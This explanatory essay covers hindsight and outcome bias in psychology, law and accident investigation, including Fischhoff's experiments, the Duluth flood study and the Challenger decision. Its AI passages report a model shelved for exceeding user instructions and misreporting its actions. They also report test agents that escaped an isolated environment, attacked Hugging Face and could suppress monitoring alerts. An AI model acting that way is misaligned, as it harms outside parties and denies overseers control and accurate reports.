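# Hindsight bias in judging AI incidents, catastrophes and forecasts

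## What is hindsight bias, and how well is it established?

Hindsight bias, also called the "knew it all along" effect, is the tendency, after learning the outcome of an event, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable that outcome was beforehand. A voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency might look back after the November election and put the August chance at 80%. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), the review that gives this example, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias, on topics including medical diagnoses, labour disputes, terrorist attacks and business start-ups. The bias matters most when one person must judge another's foresight. In a negligence case, for example, jurors judge the defendant knowing about harm that the defendant did not know about at the time.

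Psychologists use the term outcome knowledge for knowing how an event turned out when judging what came before it. Such knowledge often should change one's mind. Roese and Vohs distinguish learning from bias by the point in time a conclusion is about. Suppose a recent X-ray plainly shows a tumour. The doctor who treats the patient now should use it. But another doctor may testify that a colleague should have spotted the tumour on an earlier X-ray, which looks normal to the unaided eye. That witness is using the later X-ray to judge someone who had only the earlier one. Outcome bias is a separate error that concerns how good a decision was rather than how likely its result was.

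### Fischhoff's three experiments

Historians had long remarked that the past looks inevitable to people who study it. Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested this directly in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which was published in 1975 and reprinted in a journal of health-care safety in 2003. The paper calls the effect creeping determinism, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. Fischhoff meant the phrase to contrast with philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen.

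Experiment 1 used descriptions, about 150 words each, of four events that the students were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. The foresight group read only the description. The four hindsight groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read a false report. Every student then assigned the four outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%, and rated on a seven-point scale how much each item in the description had mattered.

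The Gurkha passage, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later retold in the essay *Hindsight bias*, gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited their raids, and the older British commanders knew only how to fight on the plains. The foresight group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while the group that had read of a British victory gave it 57.2%. These probabilities correspond to odds of about 0.51 to 1 and 1.34 to 1, which differ by a factor of 2.6. Reading the result therefore affected these students' estimates as much as evidence 2.6 times as likely to appear if the British were going to win as if they were not.

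The experiment used two of the events twice, with different students, which gave six runs and 24 comparisons of this sort. The probability rose in all 24, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8. On average, the odds rose by a factor of just under 2. This factor was larger for outcomes that the foresight group had thought unlikely. True and false reports both produced the rise. Only 2.1% of students in the hindsight groups gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

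Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the Gurkha passage was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students in a Hebrew-speaking class rated its importance at 4.28 if they were given no outcome, 5.78 if they had read that the British won, and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won.

As Fischhoff pointed out, this does not yet prove a bias. The war happened only once, so nobody can check whether 34% or 57% was the right probability. The outcome is also evidence. A judge who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four wars just like this one might start at 50%, then reasonably move to 60% after learning that they had now won three of five. Some of the rise in Experiment 1 could be this kind of learning.

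Experiment 2 addressed that possibility by asking eighty students, who read the descriptions with an outcome attached, to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The right answer was therefore the one a foresight group would give, whatever the outcome had taught them. The students still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher on average than the foresight groups did. This gap was not reliably smaller than the 10.8 points for students who had no such instruction.

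The Gurkha war, however, showed little hindsight bias in Experiment 2. The Hebrew-speaking class, which provided the foresight estimate, put the probability of a British victory at 29.4%, and students who tried to ignore a report of that victory put it at 29.8%. Two of the war's other three outcomes were rated slightly less likely in hindsight. Averaged over all four outcomes, the estimates rose by about one point, compared with between 8 and 14 points for the other three events. Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than sampling error. Another weakness is that Experiment 2 had no foresight group of its own, so it compares students who took part in different sessions and, for some events, at different universities.

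Experiment 3 had its own foresight group. Ninety-four students guessed how students elsewhere in Israel, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Students without outcome knowledge guessed well, on average within 3.5 points of the actual answers from the uninformed students of Experiment 1. Students who knew an outcome credited their uninformed peers with more foresight than that, by 8.7 points on average and in 14 of 16 comparisons. Their guesses are partly defensible, since a reader who doubts his own grasp of a passage may take the outcome as a hint of what sharper readers saw in it. This defence does not apply to Experiment 2, which asked students about themselves.

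Mean probability (%) given to each outcome of the British–Gurkha war, first by students without outcome knowledge and then by students who had read that this outcome occurred:

| Reported outcome | Experiment 1: own judgment | Experiment 2: "as if you did not know" | Experiment 3: guess at others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 → 57.2 | 29.4 → 29.8 | 26.4 → 39.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 → 38.4 | 23.5 → 21.7 | 24.5 → 42.6 |
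| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3 → 48.0 | 34.7 → 31.9 | 29.5 → 26.6 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3 → 27.0 | 12.4 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 26.2 |

The students in these experiments had never made a prediction. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people who had, and Fischhoff summarised the results in the same paper. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the USSR in early 1972, they asked people to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. More of the events they had called very unlikely took place than their forecasts implied, but afterwards they remembered calling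 almost none of those events very unlikely.

### How well the effect replicates

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, have estimated the size of the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an average correlation of r = .17 between having outcome knowledge and the judgment people gave. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found d = .39, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. These results are similar, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35. If judgments follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that a randomly chosen member of the hindsight group gives a higher figure than a randomly chosen member of the foresight group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect is therefore modest for any one person. Pooled averages are also too high when researchers leave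 null results unpublished, so replications with a plan fixed in advance are useful.

Few studies have directly replicated Fischhoff's 1975 paper. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Experiment 2 as closely as they could with 890 people and found the bias, with a mean d of 0.60. They also repeated an experiment on judgments about the future from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), this time with 608 people, and found a mean d of 0.40. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil, preregistered their plan, and added questions about symptoms of depression. They found no difference between judgments made with and without outcome knowledge. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12.

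The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists both studies and another failed replication, Pinto (2024), *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)*, which also looked at depressive symptoms. The atlas's quotation of Pinto's result is almost word for word a sentence from the abstract by Seda and colleagues, so the two records may well describe the same data. If they do, the atlas lists one successful replication and one failure, rather than two failures.

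Sample size explains at most part of the conflict. If both teams split their participants evenly over one foresight and four hindsight groups, each group had about 178 people in the 2021 study and about 86 in the Brazilian one. With a true effect of d = .39, a comparison between two groups would be significant about 95% of the time in the larger study and about 70% of the time in the smaller one, so a single non-significant result in Brazil would be unremarkable. The pooled estimate of 0.12 is harder to explain by sample size. Its 95% confidence interval, printed as 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on the estimate and may contain a misprint, but its upper end is still well below 0.60. The population, the translation or the way people understood the task probably differed, and neither study can show which. Even Fischhoff's original 1975 results could have led to such a conflict, because anyone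 who repeated Experiment 2 with only the Gurkha passage and got his exact numbers would have reported a failure to replicate.

Rubin, writing on preregistration, cites a survey by Blank and co-authors of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had fixed their questions and analysis in advance should have been less likely to feel that they had expected their findings all along, but the correlation was −.01. Blank and co-authors concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". This is weaker evidence than a failed experiment would be, because self-reports of how expected a result was are a crude measure. Still, it is consistent with an effect that is real on average but varies between settings, so the 10.8 points found in 1975 may not hold in a new case.

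### Distorted memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Some of the unevenness may arise because researchers use one name for different things. Roese and Vohs distinguish three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"), and researchers can detect it only when they have a record of that judgment, as in the Nixon study. Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). It is the component closest to creeping determinism, and researchers can measure it with or without an earlier forecast. Foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict the event ("I knew it would happen"). In law, foreseeability instead concerns whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm from what was known at the time, but a juror who feels that he would have predicted the harm will find it hard to separate the two.

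The components of hindsight bias can occur separately. Blank and Nestler (2006) studied reactions to Leipzig's failed bid for the Olympic Games and found that people saw the failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable. These beliefs are compatible, because the bid could have been doomed without anyone outside the committee being able to tell. It would be odd to call an event foreseeable but not inevitable, because people could only have foreseen it if it was already going to happen. Roese and Vohs therefore arrange the components in three levels, with memory at the bottom, inevitability in the middle and foreseeability at the top, and propose that a change in the upper beliefs tends to change the lower ones too. They acknowledged that this arrangement had little experimental support.

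### Where the bias comes from

In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) judged that no single theory could explain every form of the effect, and that still seems right. Fischhoff guessed that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about the event, without noticing. An older rival explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the true answer and adjust too little away from it.

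Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight Bias: A By-product of Knowledge Updating*, turned the idea of absorption into a working model, RAFT (Reconstruction After Feedback with Take the Best). Take the Best is a rule of thumb in which a person goes through clues in order of reliability and decides by the first one that favours either option. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. The most reliable clue is whether a city has an airport. The person knows that city B has none but doesn't know about city A, so this clue decides nothing. The next clue is whether a city has a university. Only B has one, so the person answers B. After learning that A is larger, the person assumes that A probably has an airport. A month later, the person is asked what their first answer was, can't recall it, and goes through the clues again. This time the airport clue favours A, so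 the person "remembers" having said A.

The model thus predicts, for each item, whether the bias will appear. It should not appear if the person recalls the original answer or if the new knowledge leaves the deciding clue unchanged. People with fewer gaps in their knowledge should show less bias, and computer simulations of RAFT produced this result. The 1991 meta-analysis had found the same pattern in people, with less bias among those more experienced with the task.

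If knowledge updating causes hindsight bias, then learning anything useful about a subject should distort people's memory of their earlier estimates, even if they never see the answers to the questions they were asked. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) tested this with the populations of countries, as Kreis (2025) recounts in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, then repeated the experiment with the sugar content of foods, which people know better. The 300 participants in the final sample first estimated the grams of sugar in 32 foods. One group then saw the true values for those foods, and a second group saw the true values for 32 other foods. A third group saw the same numbers as the first, labelled as the longitudes of European cities, and a control group read an unrelated text.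 Everyone then tried to recall their original estimates, and afterwards estimated the sugar in a new set of foods.

Recalled estimates moved towards the truth by an average of 2.9 grams in the group that had seen the answers and 2.3 grams in the group that had seen only other foods. They did not do so in the longitude group or the control group. Anchoring does not easily explain either result. It gives no reason why seeing the sugar content of a plum should distort the memory of an estimate for a kiwi, and it suggests that the right number should affect memory even under the wrong label. The same information that produced hindsight bias in the first two groups also improved their estimates for new foods, by 6.6 and 3.7 grams respectively.

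This evidence has limits. The analysis left out recalled estimates that matched the originals exactly, which were between 33% and 40% of the total, depending on the group, so the figures describe only what happens when people do not reproduce their earlier answer. Recalled estimates also moved less than the estimates for new foods improved. If people were simply judging afresh with better knowledge, the two changes should have been about equal, so Kreis infers that something else affects recall, perhaps traces of the original answer. Anchoring might be better supported in a design where each number comes just before the question it could influence.

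Estimating grams of sugar is also very different from judging a war in Nepal. For events that have causes and unfold as a story, the leading account of hindsight bias is sense-making. People look for an explanation of what happened, and once they have a good one, the outcome seems to follow from it. Roese and Vohs cite Robyn Dawes's point that people looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many results, but in hindsight they focus on the one result that occurred and connect the causes that lead to it in a single chain, which leaves little room for chance. Fischhoff had compared this to solving a maze backwards, without ever meeting the wrong turns.

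In *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, Blank and Nestler use RAFT and related models to explain distorted memory, and causal models to explain judgments of probability. The two kinds of explanation also make different predictions. On the sense-making account, a surprising outcome produces a strong bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise, and little bias otherwise. On the updating account, relevant information is enough to produce the bias, even without an explanation. How long the bias lasts could provide another test. When people are told a few true values, what they learn about the wider range of quantities lasts for up to four months. A bias that comes from updating should last as long, whereas one that comes from anchoring on particular numbers should fade as people forget them. Kreis and her co-authors proposed this comparison for future research.

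In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff attributes the bias to people's failure to realise how far observing an event has changed their view of the world. On this account, the change itself can be a sound result of learning. The participants who had learned about sugar were right to estimate new foods differently, but they were mistaken about what they had thought ten minutes earlier. Fischhoff calls this failure a form of overconfidence, since people who underestimate how much they had to learn will find little in the past surprising and may often be surprised in the future. He reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

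## How does a bad outcome change the verdict on a decision, and what corrects it?

Outcome bias is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. It can make a person judge a decision unfairly even without hindsight bias. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. A reviewer who accepts that the risk was 8% may still think worse of the surgeon than if the patient had lived. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) treats outcome bias as independent of hindsight bias because it appears even when people have been told the odds.

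The 8% figure comes from Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In their case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In different versions, he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and gave higher ratings when the operation succeeded. Each student saw both outcomes, and some said they gave the same rating both times because they remembered their first answer.

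Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). They rated the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although they come from a single story. Even after a failure, people on balance approved of the decision. No group read the case without an outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

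It is also debatable how much of this is a mistake. Only 44 participants, about 6%, said that one should not take the outcome into account. Their ratings still differed by outcome (d = 0.64), but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08, and they stated the principle only after giving their rating. Almost everyone else was applying a standard they believed in. The argument against that standard is that the man and his physician could choose whether to take an 8% risk but could not control the outcome.

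### When an outcome is evidence about the decision

In the bypass story, the reader knows the relevant odds. Real reviewers often know much less about what the decision-maker did or knew, so they can learn something from the outcome. Suppose a careful laboratory's release of an AI model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a careless laboratory's release has a 10% chance. An outsider who cannot tell which kind of laboratory this is starts at even odds. If the release causes serious harm, the odds become 10 to 1 that the laboratory was careless, a probability of about 91%. If the release is harmless, the odds become 90 to 99, and the probability of carelessness falls only from 50% to about 48%. Even after ten harmless releases in a row, with independent risks, it would still be about 28%.

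It can therefore be right to think much worse of a laboratory after a disaster but hardly any better of it after a release without incident. This inference holds only when we don't know how careful the laboratory was. If the records show that it took every precaution a careful laboratory would take, then this was the 1% case, and holding the harm against it would be outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey accepted this point in a later paper, which the law professor Sanchirico quotes in *Finding Error* (2003). They called an outcome "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the decision-maker knew more than the judge, or ought to have. Sanchirico adds that readers of their own medical cases could imagine that the doctor knew something about the patient that the story left out. The 2023 result fits that objection, since the outcome mattered more when the physician decided than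 when the patient did. But people may also just be harder on doctors whose patients die.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 went well, but that is weak evidence that the company's caution was needless. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model but released only its smallest version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. If releasing everything in February had carried a 10% chance of serious harm, it would still have gone well nine times out of ten. That release never happened, so nobody could observe its outcome. The full model's record after November is better evidence of how dangerous GPT-2 was, but OpenAI did not have that record in February.

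In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Because the model wasn't released, there is no outcome to judge the decision by. Anyone who calls it prudent or timid has to argue from the test results and the standard OpenAI applied to them, which is also the right way to judge a decision to release a model.

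### The Hand formula and the flood experiment

Courts nearly always judge a defendant's care after the harm has happened. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave negligence law a formula for this. A defendant who didn't take a precaution is liable if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss. P has to be the probability at the time of the defendant's choice, and hindsight bias can raise a court's estimate of it.

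Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students, who listened to a half-hour recording with slides. In the recording, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when no boats ran. Ice or debris caught under the bridge could dam the river and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator was worth paying for if the yearly probability of a flood exceeded 10%.

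The foresight group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The hindsight group heard the same witnesses at a trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the foresight group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57.7% of the hindsight group found the city negligent for not having one. A third group also heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of all the ways things might have gone differently, and 56.0% of them found the city negligent.

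Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the foresight group may have been wrong, because people may underrate dangers that have not yet occurred. The evidence in the case makes that less likely. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or 8.3%, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. Including the year of the flood raises the figure to six in 61, or 9.8%, still below the threshold. However, the bridge was new and might cause floods in years that would once have been safe.

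The size of the gap should be interpreted cautiously. The students did not deliberate as a jury does, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A trial also prompts people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not. The students' probability estimates were bunched near the threshold, with 14 people choosing 5% and 11 choosing 15%. Those who found against the city gave an average estimate of 17.8%, close to the 15.9% average among those who had wanted the operator in foresight. Some students may therefore have decided on liability first and picked a number to match. The bunching also means that a small shift in perceived risk could carry many people over the 10% line, so the 34-point gap in verdicts need not reflect a large error about probability.

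The warning failed in this experiment, but the experiment alone was too small to rule out that such a warning removes much of the bias. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a reduction of about 29 points to an increase of about 25. Earlier studies of warnings, which Kamin and Rachlinski cite, had also found no benefit, and they are a stronger reason to doubt that warnings help.

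### How much hindsight is rational?

Sanchirico objects that jurors usually have to judge what someone else knew. A manufacturer understands its product better than a juror does, and may not be willing or able to disclose everything it knew. An accident is evidence that the product was dangerous and, if the manufacturer was in a position to see the danger, that the manufacturer saw it.

Sanchirico uses urns to calculate the size of this effect. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other holds the reverse, and a coin toss decides which one to use. Group 1 privately sees one ball, which the experimenter then puts back. Group 2 knows about this draw but not the ball's colour. A second ball, drawn in front of everybody, is red. Group 2 must now estimate the probability that Group 1 gave, before the second draw, to the urn being mostly red. That probability was 75% if the private ball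 was red and 25% if it was black.

Before the public draw, the two colours were equally likely, so Group 2's average estimate of Group 1's belief was 50%. The public red ball makes it 75% likely that the urn is mostly red. The chance that the private ball was red becomes 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, and Group 2's average estimate of Group 1's earlier belief rises to about 56%. Group 2's own belief that the urn is mostly red rises from 50% to 75%. Group 2 can therefore rationally credit Group 1, which was better informed, with about six points of extra foresight, but not with all 25.

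In the flood case, a student could reasonably assume that the city had run the bridge for months and so knew more than the witnesses conveyed about what might get stuck under it. But Sanchirico also finds the instructions ambiguous. If students were supposed to give the probability they themselves would have estimated beforehand, the city's knowledge could not justify a higher figure. The experiment cannot show how much of the 34 points came from error and how much from sound inference.

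Reforms that remove hindsight bias could make verdicts less accurate if jurors otherwise infer too little from an accident about what the defendant knew, because the bias may partly make up for this. Peters adds that other features of the system favour defendants, including jurors' distrust of plaintiffs' motives and the obstacles to bringing a claim. He would therefore try even-handed changes first, such as deciding liability before jurors hear about the damages. In one mock-trial study, this helped defendants win more often, but plaintiffs who won received more. Jurors would usually still know under this approach that an accident happened. Other scholars have proposed strict liability, which removes the judgment of care that hindsight can distort but makes defendants pay even if they were careful.

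### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, and calls it "entirely foreseeable". The state is suing under unfair-competition and nuisance statutes rather than for negligence, so the Hand formula may never come up, but hindsight bias could still affect judgments of whether the attack was foreseeable.

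One protection against hindsight bias is to sort the state's allegations, which the court has yet to test, by date. The strongest is that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. If the state can prove this, there were warning signs about these same agents before the harm. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and removed safeguards while testing them. Its allegation that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade is weaker, because a general warning does not show that this test was likely to go wrong.

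Other allegations concern what came to light later. The state points to similar attacks identified since July. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as the Associated Press reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state also says OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. These facts bear on what was foreseeable in July only if OpenAI already knew them or should have. However, the state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates. That request concerns future risk, so the attack and everything discovered since are proper evidence for it.

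Sanchirico's two conditions fit the dispute well. OpenAI was in a position to know about its own tests, and the state accuses it of withholding details. If the company does withhold its records, a court has more reason to infer what it knew from what happened. Full records would make that inference unnecessary. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The second point is a poor defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI could anticipate a problem that every lab has identified, though it may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement.

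### Written reasons and pre-mortems

Kamin and Rachlinski's judge asked jurors to imagine other outcomes but did not make them write any down. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be why the warning failed, since the successful studies had all required people to state reasons or list supporting facts. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and co-authors gave neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to write one reason why each of the three might be right. Psychologists call this method "consider the opposite". A plausible explanation is that finding a reason for another diagnosis makes people reconsider the symptoms that pointed to it, while a warning does not change their account of what happened.

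Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people who knew an outcome to list either two or ten ways events could have gone otherwise. People struggled to think of ten, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives, and came to see the outcome as more inevitable. The judge in the flood experiment had told jurors to "fully explore all other possible alternative outcomes", so obeying the instruction might have made the bias worse. A verdict form that asks for two written alternatives would be a better test of the method, and Kamin and Rachlinski suggest something close to it.

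Listing alternatives may do little about outcome bias, because it corrects inflated probability estimates and outcome bias can occur without them. Some students gave both versions of the bypass case the same rating, which suggests it could help to ask reviewers how they would have rated the decision if it had turned out the other way. Aiyer and colleagues also cite Sezer and co-authors (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a judgment.

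The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem, which a team holds before it commits to a plan. The team imagines that the plan has already failed, each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team compares the lists and revises the plan. Before a risky test of AI agents, for example, the team might suppose that an agent has already attacked an outside company and ask how it escaped the test environment.

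The evidence for pre-mortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989). But those experiments examined the kind and number of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons proved correct. They also suggested that the benefit comes from treating the event as certain rather than from placing it in the past. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the study did not test whether pre-mortems lead to plans that fail less often.

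A pre-mortem also leaves a record of what the team feared, so later judges don't have to reconstruct it themselves. But the record can mislead them, because a long enough list will include almost any accident that follows. In the Duluth case, the city's disaster commission had named car accidents, boat collisions and floods as hazards of the new bridge in a memorandum, which the bakery's side submitted as evidence. If the team also writes down a rough probability for each failure, a court can see which dangers the team had reason to act on.

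## Are accidents as foreseeable as they look afterwards?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. Two well-known accounts give different answers on whether NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, should have foreseen this, though both draw on largely the same documents.

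### Two readings of the O-ring record

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, gave the first answer. Its *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) traced warnings back nine years. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the booster joint opened under load, when its designers had expected it to close. NASA engineers wrote in January 1978 that a leak could cause "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint might fail and kill the crew. That month NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe return as a sign that the danger was smaller.

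The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the events leading to the Challenger launch in the order the engineers lived through them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She uses the term "normalization of deviance" for a group's gradual acceptance of a technical anomaly as normal. Her *System Effects* (2005) explains how the engineers came to discount the signs of danger. After a flight with O-ring damage, the next often had less damage or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage arose in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that it seemed to show the booster was working as predicted.

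The engineers had also calculated a safety margin. The deepest erosion they had found in this type of joint was 0.053 inches, and tests showed that an O-ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA did ground the shuttle for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces Vaughan's reply to Feynman. She says nobody was playing Russian roulette, because analysis and experience had convinced the engineers that it was safe to fly.

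This explains why they were confident, but some of the evidence against that confidence was plain before the Challenger accident. The engineers' model had put the maximum loss from an O-ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, at 0.090 inches, but on a flight in April 1985 one lost 0.171 inches. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that this should have made the analysis of the other joints suspect too. NASA blamed an inadequate leak check and kept flying.

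In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing at launch. Foam had hit earlier shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept this much as it had accepted O-ring damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made organisational causes central to its report. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger. The board's endorsement therefore doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory.

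The resemblance between the accidents is better evidence, but both cases are disasters. Vaughan notes that shuttles returned from every mission with anomalies on many parts. To learn how well normalization predicts an accident, one would also need to count the anomalies NASA came to accept that never hurt anyone.

### The price of heeding every warning

Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), argues that hindsight makes people greatly underestimate what it costs to prevent a catastrophe. Preventing the Challenger disaster, on this argument, meant attending to every warning that seemed as severe as the one about the O-rings. (The chapter credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, though it comes from the 1975 paper that Fischhoff wrote alone.)

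Suppose a space agency has 100 equally grave warnings, one of them real, and cannot tell which. If each repair costs $10 million, the agency must spend $1 billion on all 100 repairs to be sure of preventing the disaster. If it doesn't and the disaster happens, everyone learns which warning was real, and the agency seems to have lost a crew to save $10 million.

The argument gives a more accurate price for prevention, but it doesn't show that refusing to pay was reasonable. By the Hand formula, the agency should make all 100 repairs if the disaster would cost more than $1 billion. The agency may also be able to tell which warnings are more likely to be real. Suppose its engineers would advise against launching in 80% of cases where a danger is real and 5% of cases where it isn't. About six of the 100 warnings would lead them to object, and each objection would have a 14% chance of being right.

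Thiokol's engineers made such an objection the night before the launch. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission's chapter on that decision, reconstructs the telephone conference from testimony. The forecast for launch time was below freezing. The engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, because they feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Boisjoly was asked to quantify the danger and said he couldn't. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately for half an hour, overrode their engineers and recommended launching. Robert Lund, the vice-president who had presented the original advice, later testified that they had been trying to prove the motor would fail and had been unable to do so.

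The evidence that night was mixed. Dunar and Waring, in *The Challenger Accident* (1999), a chapter of NASA's history of its Marshall centre, report that hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, while four motors fired on the ground at about 50°F had shown no such leak. But the warning was unusual. A NASA engineer, William Riehl, wrote in his notes that he was surprised Marshall wanted to fly when Thiokol didn't, and Marshall's director could not recall the centre ever knowingly overriding a contractor's decision on whether to launch. Waiting for a warmer day would also have done little harm, although Mulloy seems to have had greater disruption in mind. He objected to inventing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

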